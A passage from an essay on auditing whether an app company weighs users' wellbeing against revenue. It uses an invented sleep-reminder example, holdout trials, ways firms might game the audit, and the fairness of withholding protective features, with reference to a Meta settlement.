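| Reminder after forty minutes | +$2.00 | +0.02 | Shipped | No useful bound |
| Quieter notifications, never announced | −$0.40 | +0.01 | Shipped | At least $40 |
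| Reminder after twenty minutes instead of forty | −$5.00 | +0.04 | Rejected | At most $125 |

The firm advertised the least informative of the three decisions. The best evidence in the firm's favour is the notification change, which it never mentioned to anyone. The auditor should still check whether the firm made that change to avoid a lawsuit.

To see whether the forty-minute reminder keeps working, the auditor has the firm withhold it from a random group for a year. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* proposes requiring platforms to continuously run holdouts of at least twelve months, have an independent party audit them and publish the totals. In this firm's holdout, the gain in sleep is 0.02 standard deviations in the first month and close to zero by the twelfth, because customers have learned to swipe the reminder away. The firm then has to decide whether to redesign the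 reminder, and the auditor can see what it decides.

Finally, the auditor checks the dose and the default for each group of users. The reminder appears after forty minutes for most people, but after ninety for the tenth of customers who spend most on extras. The firm calls this personalisation. Its records show that it tested forty minutes for these customers too, expected to lose $12 of LTV on each of them and to improve their sleep by 0.15 standard deviations, and said no. That lowers the upper bound to $80. (The auditor went looking for this decision, so it deserves a little less weight than one from the random sample.)

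A single welfare weight between $40 and $80 would explain all four decisions, so the auditor doesn't have to suppose that the firm cares less about its biggest spenders. Protecting them simply costs more, though they are the people the reminder could have helped most. As for the advertisement, the reminder did protect customers, but only for less than a year.

### How a firm could game the audit

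The simplest way for a firm to evade the audit is to stop writing its reasons down. This has limited effect because the bounds depend on forecasts and outcomes, and the firm needs records of both to run its tests. The auditor can also interview the people involved separately, including some who have left. A firm that expects an audit can evade it more effectively by never testing the twenty-minute reminder, which leaves no rejection to sample. The auditor therefore needs the power to name a stricter version and have the firm try it on a small random group. If the firm refuses, the auditor could publish the refusal.

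A firm could also use lawyers to hide decisions from an auditor. According to JURIST, the Meta auditor can see only non-privileged material, and privilege generally protects what clients and lawyers tell each other to get or give legal advice. A firm could copy a lawyer into every discussion of a protective feature, or have its lawyers commission the research. According to messages shown in Oakland, Meta's lawyers have already advised staff to limit the data that Instagram's head would see.

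Privilege does not normally cover the underlying facts, though, so the auditor could still recompute the effect of a rejected reminder without reading the emails about it. They would lose the firm's forecast, which is some of the evidence about motive. A list of withheld documents would at least show how much is missing. If lawyers have withheld the reasons for 30 of the 60 sampled decisions, the auditor should say so beside any estimate of the welfare weight.

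Fixing the measures in advance prevents most survey manipulation, provided the auditor writes the questions. The firm can still influence who answers, for example by surveying people only inside the app, so the auditor should draw names from the assignment records and contact people by email. An outside survey of regret provides a second check that the firm doesn't control.

A firm could also behave well on the audited feature and recover the lost revenue elsewhere, for example by making autoplay harder to resist in the same month that it strengthens the reminder. An auditor could catch this more easily by sampling from all the firm's tests. Comparing other users with a holdout group that received none of the year's changes would also help, because it would show a rise in late-night use even if each protective feature had passed its own review.

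A company's first audit is likely to be the most revealing, because the company cannot change decisions it made before it knew an audit was coming. The auditor should therefore ask for several years of old test records while they still exist. In later audits, the records will look better because the company wrote them expecting an audit, though its behaviour may also have improved.

### Is it fair to withhold protection?

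Withholding a feature from a holdout group seems wrong if the feature does protect people. Doctors face the same problem with placebo groups, and they usually consider a trial acceptable while experts are unsure whether the treatment works. Break reminders easily meet that standard, since Skeggs and Orben found a lack of research on built-in time limits. Crisis referrals for suicidal users don't meet it, because being wrong about them could lead to a death, so an auditor should compare versions of a referral instead of withholding it.

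The holdout can also be smaller if the auditor surveys more of the customers who have the reminder, which takes no protection away from anyone. In the invented case, the auditor needs about 39,000 answers from each of two equal groups to detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. If a tenth of people answer, 390,000 customers go without the reminder. With ten answers from customers who have the reminder for every answer from the holdout, the auditor needs only about 21,600 answers from the holdout, so 216,000 customers go without it.

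At worst, those 216,000 people miss a gain of 0.02 standard deviations for a year. If there is a one in ten chance that the result leads the firm to fix the reminder, and all ten million customers then get that gain for a year, the expected benefit is more than four times that loss.

This arithmetic would not persuade someone in the holdout who slept badly all year, since people in the holdout bear the harm while others share the benefit of what is learned. Some safeguards help. The firm can leave the reminder in the settings of everyone in the holdout so that anyone can turn it on, although this makes the effect harder to detect. It can tell all its users that it runs such tests. The auditor can set a threshold in advance at which the holdout ends early. If the firm also excluded teenagers, nobody would learn whether the feature works for the people it is most often meant to protect.

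Meta's auditor won't be able to use a lasting holdout, because the settlement applies to every teenager in the states that signed it. The auditor could instead compare these teenagers with teenagers elsewhere. Greene notes that Florida, New Mexico and Texas stayed out of the settlement. But Texas reached its own agreement and New Mexico has its own court order, so only Florida is much use, and only if Meta doesn't apply the limits there anyway. The auditor could also track people's sleep in the weeks before and after they turn 18, when the limits lapse. Turning 18 also brings other changes, such as later nights out, so the auditor would need the same sleep data for people who turned 18 before the settlement.

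Randomising when each teenager gets the two-hour limit would give the auditor a clearer answer. Meta has until late February 2027 to make most of the changes, so it could introduce the limit in random order over several weeks before then without anyone getting it later than the settlement requires. The auditor could then compare teenagers who already had the limit with those still waiting.
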